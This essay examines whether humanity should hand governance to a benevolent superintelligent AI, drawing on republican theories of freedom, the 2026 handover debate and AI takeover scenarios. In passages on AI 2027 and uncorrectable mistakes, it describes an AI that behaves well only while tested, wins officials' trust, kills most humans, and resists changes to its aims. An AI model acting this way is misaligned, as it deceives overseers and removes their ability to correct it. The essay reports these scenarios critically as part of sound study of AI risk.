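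A friendly AI might ask people what they want and then do it, like a good civil servant. Sparrow replies that the government of a free people has to be "hostage to reason", meaning that it must justify itself in terms citizens accept and lose power if it fails to convince them. A friendly AI could explain itself better than any minister, but nobody could remove it if people were not convinced.

Sparrow also considers an AI guaranteed never to want to harm anyone. He thinks people would still be at its mercy, because it could harm them if it wanted to. In his view, only an AI incapable of wanting to harm people would leave them free, but he doubts that such a machine would be a genuine agent, or that anyone could build it. Luck answers the first doubt well by pointing out that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, yet they are still agents. But the guarantee has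 another flaw, which Sparrow mentions more briefly. An AI whose kindness was fixed would also have a fixed idea of what is good for people, and if people changed their own idea of it, they could not correct the AI's.

Some critics think Pettit's standard is too strict. The philosopher Thomas Simpson argued in 2017 that a large enough group of neighbours could always overpower any one person, so by this standard nobody has ever been free. A republican can answer that the neighbours would have to organise first, and that each of them has reasons to fear such gangs forming, whereas a single AI would not have to persuade anyone. Pettit also allows that domination comes in degrees, so critics who find his standard too strict can still agree that people would be much less free under this AI than under a parliament.

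The claim that nobody could stop a superintelligence is more open to doubt. Sparrow borrows it from the writers he criticises, who mostly take it for granted. If people could build a superintelligence they could reliably switch off, his argument would not apply to it.

### The comparison with God

Luck argues that every reason Sparrow gives for fearing a friendly AI applies equally to God. God could interfere in anyone's life, people could not overthrow him, and nobody could look him in the eye as an equal. If an AI's kindness does not make the people under it free, God's goodness would not make them free either. Anyone Sparrow convinces should therefore hope that God does not exist. Luck expects many people to reject that conclusion and suggests they give up the assumption that people should want to be completely free.

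He supports this with two imaginary futures. In both, a friendly AI gives humanity marvellous technologies, and people become so decadent and fearful that they decide to attack every alien civilization that might threaten their comfort. In the first future, the AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the second, the AI can act against human interests, and it stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is plainly better, although its humans are less free. He concludes that people should want "optimal" freedom, which is as much as they can have while somebody can still interfere when that is right. He compares this with the philosopher Anca Gheaus's view that parents should have some uncontrolled power over their children, because without it children could not have the care and intimacy they need.

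Some people would accept the conclusion about God. The philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote in 1997 that he hoped there was no God and did not want the universe to be like that. Even for believers, the comparison leaves out two differences between God and an AI. Luck's God is good by definition, but people could only have evidence that an AI was good. Also, some people would decide to build the AI and everybody else would have to live under it, whereas nobody decides whether God exists.

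The story about the aliens shows that humanity could have too much freedom, but it is less persuasive as a defence of being ruled, because the AI in it intervenes only to stop an atrocity. A person could want an AI to do that without wanting it to set fishing quotas and school hours. But an AI strong enough to stop all of humanity once could do so whenever it liked, so by Pettit's definition it would dominate people even if it never set a fishing quota.

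Luck therefore disputes only whether being dominated is always bad enough to rule out such an AI, not Sparrow's central claim. He also says he is not particularly confident that a real one would deserve the power. Sparrow himself allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, but he regards the prospect as a threat.

### Three verdicts on one valley

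Sparrow suspects that many writers on friendly AI overlook domination because they think of freedom as non-interference, which Isaiah Berlin called negative liberty in a 1958 lecture. On this account, a person is free to the extent that nobody stops her from doing what she might want to do. The residents of the peaceful valley are very free by this standard, since they may face fewer fines, permits and prohibitions than the citizens of any democracy today.

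A third account defines freedom as self-direction, or living by aims that are one's own. By this standard, the valley's residents are only partly free. A farmer who sells her herd to train as a nurse has personal autonomy, because she is running her own life. But the residents have no self-government, because they cannot decide together whether the valley should have a second town. Even their personal autonomy depends on how the AI keeps the peace. If it chooses the news they read so that nobody ever wants a second town, it has partly decided their aims, even though they can all do as they like. Tegmark's hidden "protector god" has the same effect.

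On Pettit's account, the residents are unfree, however pleasant their lives. He would prefer a valley where the AI shuts gates a dozen times every summer under a mandate the council can withdraw in practice. Someone who cares only about non-interference would prefer the first valley, because the gates stay open.

Each account has trouble with some cases. If freedom is only non-interference, a slave whose master never gives orders is free, which few people believe. If it is only non-domination, being able to travel and marry as they choose does not make the residents of the kind valley any freer. A person can reasonably care about all three kinds of freedom. In a successful handover, people would certainly lose their protection from domination and their self-government, but they might keep most of their personal autonomy and face less interference than they do now.

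### Autonomy and well-being

A supporter of handover might say that freedom matters only because it makes lives go better, and that a benevolent AI could give people whatever amount was good for them. In self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan began to develop in the 1970s, autonomy is one of three basic needs, along with competence and close relationships. They define autonomy as the sense that one's actions are one's own, which people can have while depending on others.

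In 2018, Shi Yu and colleagues pooled 36 samples from the United States and East Asia, covering nearly 13,000 people. The correlation between autonomy and well-being was a little under 0.5, where 1 is a perfect match, with no clear difference between the two regions. This is a strong link for psychology, but it may arise because happy people feel more in charge of their lives. Experiments are better evidence of cause. In 2008, Erika Patall and colleagues combined 41 studies of choice and found that giving people a choice, usually a small one, raised their interest in a task by about 0.3 standard deviations, a modest effect.

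A 1976 experiment by Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin in an American nursing home comes closer to life under a kind manager. Residents on one floor heard a talk about how much they could decide for themselves, and they could choose a plant to look after and which night to see a film. Residents on another floor heard that the staff would take good care of them, and they received plants that the nurses watered. Three weeks later, 93% of the first group had improved, according to the researchers' combined ratings, compared with 21% of the second. After 18 months, 7 of the 47 people in the first group had died and 13 of the 44 in the second. With groups this small, the difference in deaths could easily be chance.

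In another study, by Richard Schulz, nursing home residents did better if they could control or predict when student visitors came. After the visits ended, those who had benefited most declined, while the others stayed about the same. A manager that gave people control and later withdrew it might leave them worse off than if it had never given them any.

These results are evidence against letting an AI plan everyone's day, but they give little support to Sparrow's argument. The nursing home residents benefited from choices that the staff allowed them and could have taken back. An AI could likewise let people choose their plants, films and careers, and this might preserve most of the benefit that psychologists have measured.

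The evidence on self-government is thinner. Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer analysed interviews with more than 6,000 Swiss residents from the early 1990s, and reported in 2000 that people were happier in cantons where citizens voted directly on more issues. Foreigners, who lived under the same laws but could not vote, seemed to gain less, which suggests that taking part adds to happiness beyond the effect of good government. But David Dorn and colleagues later found no robust link between direct democracy and happiness in newer Swiss data. Anyone who thinks self-government is worth keeping will probably have to defend it for its own sake, as Pettit does, rather than as a source of happiness.

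### The case for handing over

In late 2026, people close to AI development began to argue publicly about this question. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defended handover in an October essay called "Against Against Handover". In the fifth version of handover he describes, which he calls "God", people first build a godlike AI and satisfy themselves that it is fully aligned. In a passage quoted in Ruxandra Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026), Alexander says that at that point he would "rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity", and asks why people should not simply tell it to arrange the world as it sees fit.

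One defense of rule by a benevolent AI treats government as a service. People want clean water from their taps, but few want to run the pumps, so if a machine runs them better, nobody has lost anything. Supporters also point to self-driving cars. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports that they think refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical once AI is demonstrably better than people at curing disease and preventing disasters.

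The comparison with a self-driving car works for the technical parts of government, such as pumping water. But a passenger still chooses the destination, and much of politics is about choosing goals. An AI could deliver water to farms or leave it in the river equally well, and someone has to decide which it should do. Letting the AI make that decision too makes sense only if it knows better than people what they should want, which is a much bigger claim than that it can carry out their decisions well.

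Three weeks before writing her essay, Teslo had moved to San Francisco, where she found people treating handover to AI as inevitable. A man who builds AI at a large company told her that he didn't prefer this outcome, but that he saw no other option once superintelligence existed, and that it was better than everybody dying. She asks what democracy would then mean, and at what point most of humanity would have consented. She also doubts that anyone could show that the AI was benevolent. Even if someone could, that would not show that people had consented to its rule.

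In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Jack Despain Zhou (2026) gives a more personal answer: "I do not consent." He was about to become a father and did not want his daughter to grow up in a future that somebody else had designed. He argues that every person, society and AI is a coalition of conflicting wills, with no single true wish for an AI to discover and carry out. If so, Moret's extrapolation of people's wishes would be impossible. Zhou thinks a ruler who ended the struggle between these wills for good would create permanent losers, who would be right to resist.

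People who lose an election can try again in four years, which supports Zhou's emphasis on the word "permanent". His other argument is about effort. He describes a friend who had never played a speedrun of Pokémon Blue, a race to finish the video game, but set a world record for computer-assisted runs after prompting an AI for a couple of days. Zhou wants a future in which people perfect themselves rather than have machines solve all their problems.

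This is a weaker objection to handover than it seems. Computers have beaten the best human chess players since the 1990s, yet millions of people still play, and an AI ruler could leave plenty of room for chess, marathons and music. Politics is the exception, because people cannot practise governing themselves if their decisions no longer count.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, agrees that handover is not a good solution but thinks the AI companies have nothing better, since every alternative he knows of is either worse or too unstable to last. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, for example, wants people to stay in control by using AI to monitor AI and by keeping well-behaved systems ahead of dangerous ones. Mowshowitz notes that this would require capping the speed of progress, and that Barak does not know a good way to do so. The only plan Mowshowitz considers at least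 as good as handover is not building superintelligence.

Competition is one reason to expect instability. If one of two rival companies or armies lets its AI decide while the other waits for a committee, the first will usually act sooner. This does not prove that every alternative must fail. States have kept some dangerous weapons under agreed limits for decades, and nobody has yet tried a serious international limit on AI. But Mowshowitz is right that a promise to keep humans in control is not a plan unless it explains how those who keep it would avoid losing to those who don't. Sparrow also concludes that people should reconsider building superintelligence, but for a different reason. He would object to a handover even if it were perfectly stable.

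### What Dario Amodei denied

On 25 November 2026 Mills reported in Axios that a common view inside Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, was that superintelligent AI should have some decision-making power. She cited its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people would really want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". In a 2024 essay he had suggested an economy in which AI systems distribute resources, perhaps by standards derived from human values. Mills also cited an old company slide, revealed in a lawsuit, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

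Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he wrote that AI should answer to legitimate democratic processes. He compared the issue to old arguments for autocracy, saying that efficient decisions never justified giving up self-determination. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had mixed views on letting it complete whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control while building the same kinds of product. OpenAI's Sam Altman had also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" that month.

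Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks. Mowshowitz found the denial consistent with all of Amodei's public statements that he knew of, and doubted that Amodei had made the slide or that the company had fully approved it. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks Amodei's writing, along with more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders, makes it reasonable to infer that Amodei supports handover.

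Mills also reports Amodei saying that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions, so the remarks she cites do not show that he favours a handover. Dean Ball of OpenAI calls handover the "silent consensus" in AI safety circles, but says that people who hold this view do not always think a handover is good, so some apparent support may be resignation.

Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks matters more than his private opinions, but it is hard to apply to a river. Opening a sluice gate is a task, while deciding each morning how far to open it to serve farms, a town and a fish is governing. An AI told to "run the river well" from beginning to end would be doing both, and the council might believe it had only automated a gate.

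### A partial handover

The most detailed plan for a handover limits what people would give up. The AI Futures Project published the plan, *AI 2040*, in July 2026, and its authors include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The project presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction, and calls it "the least bad plan we currently know of". In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They make AI research public, let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and delay superintelligence until 2040.

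Alexander, who wrote some of the text but was giving his own opinion, explains the handover in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Around 2040, once people are very certain that their AIs are fully aligned, they give the AIs the "sovereignty layer" of government and keep the "policy layer" for themselves. The American president and the Chinese leader still make day-to-day decisions, but an AI controls the nuclear missiles and refuses to obey anyone who attempts a coup or orders a launch for no reason. He says this is because the remaining dangers by then, such as nuclear war or the collapse of the agreement, would come from badly behaved humans.

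In the basin, the council would go on setting the river's flow, and the AI would step in only if, say, an armed faction seized the dam. That is far less power than arranging the world as it sees fit. Sparrow also does not consider that such an AI might reduce the domination people already live under. Most people alive today have no say over the missiles that could kill them. If an AI refused to launch those missiles, a farmer in Peru might be less dominated than she is now, or at least have one safer master in place of two dangerous ones.

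But whoever controls the weapons can decide where the line between the layers runs. If the council voted to drain the river, the AI might regard that as a bad policy and allow it, or as a catastrophe and forbid it, and the council could not appeal to anyone stronger. By Pettit's standard, human governments would be like Luck's horse, choosing their own route while the AI held the reins.

The plan also leaves people little room to contest how the AIs settle conflicts between their values. Alexander expects that countries, companies or individuals would give AIs different values, and that the AIs would resolve these conflicts through economic bargaining that humans could not understand. Citizens might like the results, but they could hardly challenge a particular bargain in public. On Pettit's account, the ability to make such challenges is what makes power compatible with freedom.

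### Could people consent to it?

People often make power legitimate by agreeing to it. A patient's consent, for example, lets a surgeon do things that would otherwise be assault. Perhaps humanity could consent to rule by an AI, but it is unclear who could give that consent on its behalf. The leaders of AI companies have no authority to do so. In Alexander's account of *AI 2040*, the United States and China make the agreement, and other countries, where most of humanity lives, join as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". A global referendum would be fairer, but if 70% of the world's 8.3 billion people favoured handover, the other 2.5 billion or so would still come under a ruler they had rejected.

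Democracies routinely impose decisions on people who voted against them. This is tolerable partly because a minority can become a majority at the next election, and handing power to an AI would end that possibility. Requiring everybody to agree would protect the minority, but it would also let one person keep the whole world exposed to nuclear war, if the AI really would prevent it. Requiring a supermajority is a compromise, but the people who voted no still could not change the result later.

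Voters would also need to understand what they were agreeing to. *AI 2040* expresses the hope that trustworthy AI advisers will persuade voters of good policies. If a similar adviser recommended the handover, people would be relying on AI to tell them whether to rely on AI. They would need advice from a source with nothing to gain from the handover, just as a patient can ask for a second opinion from a surgeon who has nothing to gain from the operation.

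Future generations would not have voted. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living, and calculated from death rates that every law should lapse after 19 years. His figure is still about right, since on current trends half of the people alive roughly 17 years after a vote would have been children or not yet born at the time. Constitutions also bind people who never agreed to them, but later generations can amend them or, in the worst case, overthrow the government. If the AI cured ageing, the original voters might live for centuries, which would preserve their consent but make the votes of people born later count for less and less.

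If people could take the power back, the youngest voters could end an arrangement that their grandparents had chosen. That would answer most of these objections, but people would still have the final say, so it would no longer be a handover. John Stuart Mill argued in 1859 that a person cannot use freedom to sell himself into slavery, because he would be giving up the freedom that justified letting him choose. A handover that nobody could revoke has the same problem on a larger scale. Consent might excuse it in an emergency, as it might excuse a starving man who sold himself to feed his children, but the people who lived under it would still not be free.

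If Mowshowitz is right that people could not keep control once superintelligence existed, a referendum held afterwards would be a formality. People would need to give their consent earlier, to the decision to build it, which companies are making now.

### When the ruler also serves other species

Sparrow's friendly AI looks after people. A managing AI that served every sentient being, or every species, would sometimes interfere with people for somebody else's good. In those cases it could not defend itself as parents and doctors do, by saying that it overrode someone for their own good. Shutting the farmer's gate, for example, might not be in her interest.

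This makes little difference to Pettit's account. Governments already forbid people to torture dogs, for the dogs' sake. The law does not dominate the dog owner, because he can vote, campaign and go to court like anyone else. An AI that shut gates for the fish would dominate the farmer because she could not contest its decision, just as it would if it shut them to protect her health.

The change matters more under the other accounts of freedom. An AI that cared only about people could leave them alone most of the time, but one that also cared about cattle and carp would have to interfere a lot, because farming uses so much land. Self-direction would suffer too. A farmer who resents a rule about her diet may come to endorse it when her health improves. She has no comparable reason to endorse losing her harvest so that fish can have the water, unless she comes to believe that they have a claim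 to it.

If she comes to believe that, she may see the rule as fair, and even liberals who dislike interference usually accept it to prevent harm to others. Luck's reply is strongest here, because his AI stops humanity from harming outsiders who have no vote and cannot defend themselves. Cattle in crowded yards fit that description well. No human majority can be relied on to protect them, because the majority is doing the harm. The case for a ruler that people cannot control is therefore stronger when the ruler protects animals than when it protects people from their own mistakes.

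It still falls short of Alexander's "God". Stopping the worst treatment of cattle would require power over farms and slaughterhouses, not over where people live or what they teach their children. Human legislatures have also sometimes restrained a majority for the sake of animals. Britain and other European countries, for example, banned cages they considered cruel. But legislatures have done this slowly and for a small share of the animals.

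If a dog with a kind owner is enslaved, as Sparrow says, then humans already dominate hundreds of millions of dogs and billions of farm animals. A republican could reply that domination wrongs only those who are able to govern themselves, and that a dog, unlike a farmer, has no laws it would rather live under. That limit is reasonable, but it makes dogs a poor example of what is wrong with domination. If domination also wrongs animals, then a cow whose farmer loses power to a kinder AI is still dominated, and a farmer who objects to the AI's power has held the same kind of power over the cow.

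## Would the AI go on caring for people as they are?

People debating handover mostly assume that the AI stays kind. But even if the AI never turned against humans, a plan to protect all life could leave them dead, altered, or unable to look after themselves.

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the better-known danger, an AI that is truly indifferent to humans and other sentient life. He argues that it would destroy them all, even without a grudge, because it could find other uses for the land and sunlight they depend on. Even if an AI were built to look after living things, people's safety would depend on what exactly it cared about, how much it cared, and whether anyone could still correct it.

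### People bred to please

People began to turn wolves into dogs at least 15,000 years ago. Over many generations, they kept the animals that had more of the traits they liked in wolves and fewer of the others. Today there are hundreds of millions of dogs and perhaps 250,000 wolves. Some dogs, such as pugs, struggle to breathe because breeders liked flat faces.

An AI could do something similar to people. Suppose its training leaves it valuing something close to human welfare, such as contented faces and grateful messages. While it has few options, the best way to get these is to serve real people well, so everyone believes it cares about them. Once it can edit genes or design new creatures, it finds that ordinary humans are a poor source of gratitude because they quarrel, get bored and complain, so it creates a gentler breed that would supply more of what it values on less land.

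In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that preserves a version of humanity edited to suit its tastes. They point out that humans who love nature might edit it too, by removing the mosquitoes that kill children. They also warn that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time is not necessarily 95% nice, because quite different values could produce the same behaviour in the situations its builders have seen. As an extreme case, they describe an AI that shares every human value except the wish for novelty, and so repeats the same best day for ever. They don't expect this to happen, because engineers who could get that close could almost surely stop the AI before they had finished the job.

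Minsky hoped that computers might keep people as pets. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies (Chapters 5 & 6)*, a student's summary (Dineen, 2026), reports the book's answer that humans are too flawed for an AI to want them. For Minsky's hope to come true, an AI would have to prefer people to any pet it could design.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has an ending of this kind. A company trains a system called Agent-4 mainly to succeed at difficult tasks, and it comes to like research and success but cares almost nothing for what humans want. The systems that follow it win the trust of officials. By 2029 most diseases have cures, and poverty has ended. In mid-2030 the AI decides that people are in the way of its factories and solar panels, so it kills nearly all of them with biological weapons and hunts down the survivors with drones. Afterwards it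 makes human-like creatures, "to humans what corgis are to wolves". They sit all day in something like an office, looking at reports of the AI's work and excitedly approving of everything, because their approval satisfies some of Agent-4's drives. A memory bank holds the genomes of Earth's animals and plants, humans included, along with scans of some of their brains.

The scenario also has an ending in which people slow down and stay in control, and the project says it is not particularly attached to the details of either ending. Agent-4 is not a steward, but its memory bank should worry anyone who would put a holist AI in charge, because if the species is what matters, a stored genome and a few thousand living specimens might count as a success.

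For an AI to remake people into something it liked better, as humans bred wolves into dogs, its builders would have to fail to give it the values they intended, and not notice. The AI would also have to be fond of a type of creature rather than of particular people. If it were fond of particular people, it would not want to replace them, just as a mother who likes cheerful children does not exchange her own child for a more cheerful one.

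Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* reverses the comparison with dogs, making humans the breeders and AI the animal they are taming. Natural selection tends to produce selfishness, but dog breeders got rid of aggressive dogs, and most breeds are friendly. This is a good reason for hope as long as people are choosing among systems weaker than themselves. But a breeder can see whether a dog bites, whereas Agent-4 recognises when it is being tested and behaves well until the test is over. Selection of that kind would favour AIs that are good at looking friendly. A review in Lawfare objects more broadly that Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis depends on questions they have not settled, including how hard it is to give an AI the intended values and whether an AI with the wrong ones could overthrow humanity.

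Any powerful AI that valued something about people might replace them with creatures that had more of it. An AI that served all life would have a further reason to alter people, because they kill animals for meat. Pearce would change lions so that they no longer hurt zebras, and people kill far more animals than lions do. Removing people's appetite for meat might be cheaper than replacing every farm and kinder than banning meat. Like the aliens in Williams's thought experiment, the AI could do it painlessly, and the altered humans would probably be glad that it had.

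### How little kindness would be enough?

An AI's care for people might not need to be strong if sparing them took only a small share of its resources. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, put this argument to Soares in an online exchange in 2023. He observed that people care a little about creatures in their power. They kill cows to get something they want, but not for arbitrarily small reasons. Christiano thinks humanity would devote far more than a millionth of its resources to what weaker beings want. An AI a million times less kind than that might still spare people, because its resources would be so large.

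The numbers support him, since the Earth catches only about one two-billionth of the sun's light. An AI that could collect the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving the planet alone. If it was willing to give up only a trillionth of the sun's output, it could not leave the Earth all its sunlight, but people would still have about 20 times as much energy as they use today. If it controlled several hundred stars like the sun, a trillionth of their total output would match all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

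Christiano expects some kindness from AIs mainly because humans, the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed, show some. AIs also learn to imitate humans, and their training rewards them for seeming kind. He therefore thinks nobody can be confident that an AI's concern for people would be practically zero.

Soares replied that an AI could care a little about what people want and still ruin them. It might grant every wish that fitted a small energy budget, so that only people who wished carefully would survive. If it tried to satisfy a baby's preferences, it would have to decide whether the baby should ever grow up. Yudkowsky and Soares add other cases as illustrations rather than predictions. The AI might build people a small world that fulfilled their wishes for revenge as well as for love. Or it might save space by copying their brains into a computer and leaving the copies alone.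 The first person to master the system could then rule the others until the stars burned out.

Soares also doubted that humans have the sort of kindness Christiano described. He said he might pay five dollars to give all the world's fish what they wanted, but if the same money could raise them to a level where they understood friendship, he would choose that instead. The fish have not asked for this change, and an AI with its own ideals might likewise improve people in ways they have not asked for.

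Christiano answered that when ordinary people find that a creature hates their help, they try something else. They don't need a complete theory of what it would want on reflection to notice that it doesn't want to die. He conceded that some utilitarians might keep helping anyway.

Christiano has the better argument here, because asking people first and stopping if they object is a fairly simple rule. Soares himself moved somewhat towards the view that an AI with odd values would keep people and warp them rather than kill them, but that would still be a bad outcome for people. Christiano still thought there was about a 50% chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people, since they might die in the conflict or get in the way of the AI's higher priorities.

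A slight concern protects people only when the AI has little to gain by harming them. An AI that wanted to do mathematics could do it almost anywhere, so it would lose little by leaving the Earth to people. An AI that served all life would lose much more, because the hens, fish and insects it cared about live here too, and people use much of the land and water. It would probably care about humans far more than slightly, but it would have to weigh that concern against others just as strong. People might therefore be safer with an AI that hardly cared about them and could pursue its goals elsewhere than with one that served all life.

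*Epistle to the Successor* is addressed to a future AI and appeals to its prudence rather than its kindness. It argues that the AI should keep its options open because it will later know much more than it does now. Bringing back a biosphere it had destroyed would take a lot of resources, and the revived humans would trust it less. This gives even a selfish AI some reason to spare life on Earth. But the AI in *AI 2027* kills everyone and still keeps its options open by storing genomes and brain scans.

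### Bees, jellyfish and plankton

Many species live beside others that could destroy them. In Ethiopia, gelada monkeys let wolves wander among their young. The wolves seem to find rodents more easily near the monkeys and may keep other predators away. People could probably exterminate bees but protect them because they pollinate crops. Swimmers and jellyfish can hurt each other but mostly keep apart, and people hardly think about plankton.

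Some optimists conclude that even an AI with goals opposed to ours would probably cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them. A more capable AI would be better at killing humans, but it would also be better at trading with them or finding resources elsewhere, so greater capability doesn't by itself make the worst outcome more likely.

This argument's weakness is its choice of examples. Most of the species that people leave alone live in places people don't want, such as the deep sea. A fairer comparison is with large animals whose land was good for farming. The aurochs, the wild ancestor of farm cattle, went extinct when the last one died in Poland in 1627, and its tame descendants now weigh more in total than all humans.

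A managing AI could not keep away from people or ignore them, because managing them would be part of its job. That leaves cooperation, which lasts only while both sides gain from it. American farmers, for example, cooperated with horses until they could buy tractors. The optimists accept that an AI might in effect farm humans, but don't think this would have to be a catastrophe. They point to Bengal cats, which don't have to hunt for food and may well have easier lives than their wild ancestor, the Asian leopard cat. But any such benefit went to a new breed rather than to existing leopard cats. Breeders produced Bengals by crossing leopard cats with house cats and choosing which kittens would reproduce.

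A sentient AI might have moral reasons to treat people well. Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, proposes eight principles that such an AI might hold, with a rough level of confidence in each. Van Belle has high confidence that the AI would treat weaker beings as it hoped its own more powerful successors would treat it, and that it would protect any being that might be sentient. Van Belle also has high confidence that it would preserve older species in case they had something it could not replace, such as human experiences that depend on having a body. But the principles held with high confidence also include the AI putting its own needs above those of less sentient beings. Van Belle has little confidence that it would feel any special duty to its creators, and states that no empirical evidence supports the list.

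Human behaviour gives some discouraging evidence about the first principle. People would presumably like any superior beings they met to treat them kindly, yet they keep hens in cages. The other two principles would give most people little protection. A small sample of humans would be enough to preserve human experience, and a rule that protects every possibly sentient being also protects ants, so it can't settle a conflict between ants and people.

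### When nobody else can run the river

People could also lose control to an AI that never harmed or altered anybody. In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues described how this might happen and called it gradual disempowerment. They argue that economies and states have served people reasonably well partly because companies needed workers and states needed taxpayers and soldiers.

As machines become better and cheaper at these jobs, that need disappears. An employer who keeps human staff loses business to one who doesn't. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, and the companies can use their growing wealth to influence the laws that might have slowed them down. This process doesn't require any AI to plot against people, and it would continue even if every AI did exactly what its owner intended. Kulveit and colleagues think it could even end in human extinction,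 because keeping people alive and well takes a lot of resources.

In the river basin, the farms once paid for the council and supplied most of its members. Suppose machines now grow the food, and the AI sells electricity to pay for the schools. The council still meets, but all its money comes from the AI, so even if it could find engineers to run the gates, it could not pay them.

*AI 2027* shows how pleasant such a decline might feel. Officials who talk to their AI for hours every day come to dread losing it as they would dread losing both a laptop and a best friend. They still have to approve its most important decisions, and they almost always do. Mercatus Center's *The Big AI Risk We’re Not Talking About* argues that dependence and domestication are much more likely than extinction, and also compares people's future with the wolf's.

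This could happen with any AI that did most of the work, including one that cared only about humans. But if an AI also managed wild animals, as in Pearce's programme, those animals would come to depend on it too, and the people who cared most about them would then have the strongest reason to leave it running.

The argument assumes that institutions stop serving people they no longer need. Pensioners seem to be a counterexample, because the law protects their savings even though they no longer work and the rest of society could easily overpower them. If humans owned enough land and shares, perhaps they could live among AIs in the same way. However, the people who uphold pensioners' rights expect to grow old themselves, whereas no AI expects to become human. The human share of the world's property would also keep shrinking if AIs earned more on their investments than people did.

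Norway is better evidence against the argument. Its government has drawn much of its income from oil and gas for decades, so it depends less on taxing its citizens' work, yet it remains one of the most democratic countries in the world. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found its first big oil field in 1969, whereas many countries that were under autocrats when they found oil have stayed that way. People may therefore be able to control a state that could manage without their taxes, if they start with strong institutions and keep using them. But Norwegians still staff the ministries, the courts and the army, and nobody knows whether a democracy could survive if machines did those jobs too.

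### Mistakes that nobody can correct

Into the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborns with little or no anaesthetic, partly because many doctors believed that newborns hardly felt pain. Researchers showed that newborns do feel pain, and hospitals changed their practice. If a managing AI had a similar mistake built into it, people might be unable to correct it.

Suppose the AI's builders give it a moral theory and an estimate of which beings can feel, and part of this is wrong. The AI has a reason to protect its aims, since it would do less to achieve them if somebody replaced them. Suppose also that by the time people notice the mistake, the AI is powerful enough to stop them from correcting it. The mistake then affects everything the AI manages, perhaps for as long as the AI exists.

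Several such mistakes could end humanity. If the AI wrongly concluded that most lives contain more suffering than happiness, it might prevent all further births, including human ones. The last person would then die within about 120 years, without the AI having killed anyone. If it decided that all animals count nearly equally, it might do what Yudkowsky and Soares imagine and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that outnumber people by roughly 50 billion to one. If it wrongly believed that its data centres were full of happy minds, it might give them the Earth.

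In a 2023 parable by Soares, an AI kills every living thing and fills the galaxies with elaborate puppet shows. Nobody is left to watch, and the AI itself feels nothing. He and Yudkowsky reprint the parable in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a reply to people who would welcome humanity's replacement. The reply quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who asked whether it would be so bad if humans were not the final form of intelligent life. Yudkowsky and Soares say that they care about minds of every kind and hope humanity will one day build minds that surpass it. They call it "outright dystopian" to lock civilization into twenty-first-century values. They object to being replaced by an AI built in haste because it may not be sentient and, even if it is, probably won't want a future full of flourishing minds.

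A superintelligence might find its own mistakes, but better evidence would not correct a mistaken moral theory. If it cared about carp, it would want to know whether they can feel, and it could study the question better than any human. It could also understand that people rejected its moral theory and still have no reason, by that theory's standards, to give it up.

Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI might one day be able to act on people's extrapolated wishes, but they consider it more important that the AI let people change it, even when the change would transform what it did. They expect this willingness to be hard to preserve as AIs become more capable. In an interview with Wiblin, MacAskill likewise argues against aiming for any particular utopia, because people don't yet know enough about what the best future would be.

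Any sufficiently powerful AI could make a mistake permanent, but one that served all life would be more likely to make a mistake that nobody noticed. Humans could tell an AI that served only them if it misjudged what they wanted. Carp and ants can't tell an AI that it has underestimated their pain or overestimated their pleasures. People could speak up for them, but people also want the water and the land, so a designer who wanted to protect animals from human bias might build the AI to overrule human objections. If the designer had misjudged what animals feel, both people and animals would be stuck with the mistake.

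## What do current AI systems and the public favour?

Nobody has built an AI that could manage a biosphere, but researchers have tested what today's systems do when the interests of people and animals conflict. Most of these tests use language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn from human writing, so they pick up human attitudes to animals.

### What language models say about animals

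In *Speciesism in AI* (2025), Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues gave 17 models 1,003 short statements such as "Pheasant hunting is my favorite sport". The models recognised 86% of the statements as speciesist but judged only 34% morally wrong. They judged 69% of the statements about rabbits wrong, compared with 27% of those about sheep. For statements about fur the figure was 49%, and for those about meat it was 28%. Newer models weren't reliably more critical. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 30% of the statements wrong, and the later Claude Sonnet 4 judged 21% wrong.

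A score of 34% is low only if you already think it wrong to eat meat or wear leather. Most people in Western countries don't, and the models' answers roughly follow Western custom. In *Speciesist Bias In Large Language Models*, a summary of this research, Nair (2026) stresses the divide between farmed animals and companions. The researchers asked four models to continue sentences about killing or eating animals. The models complied with 59% of the requests about pigs, cows and chickens, but refused 95% of those about cats, dogs and dolphins.

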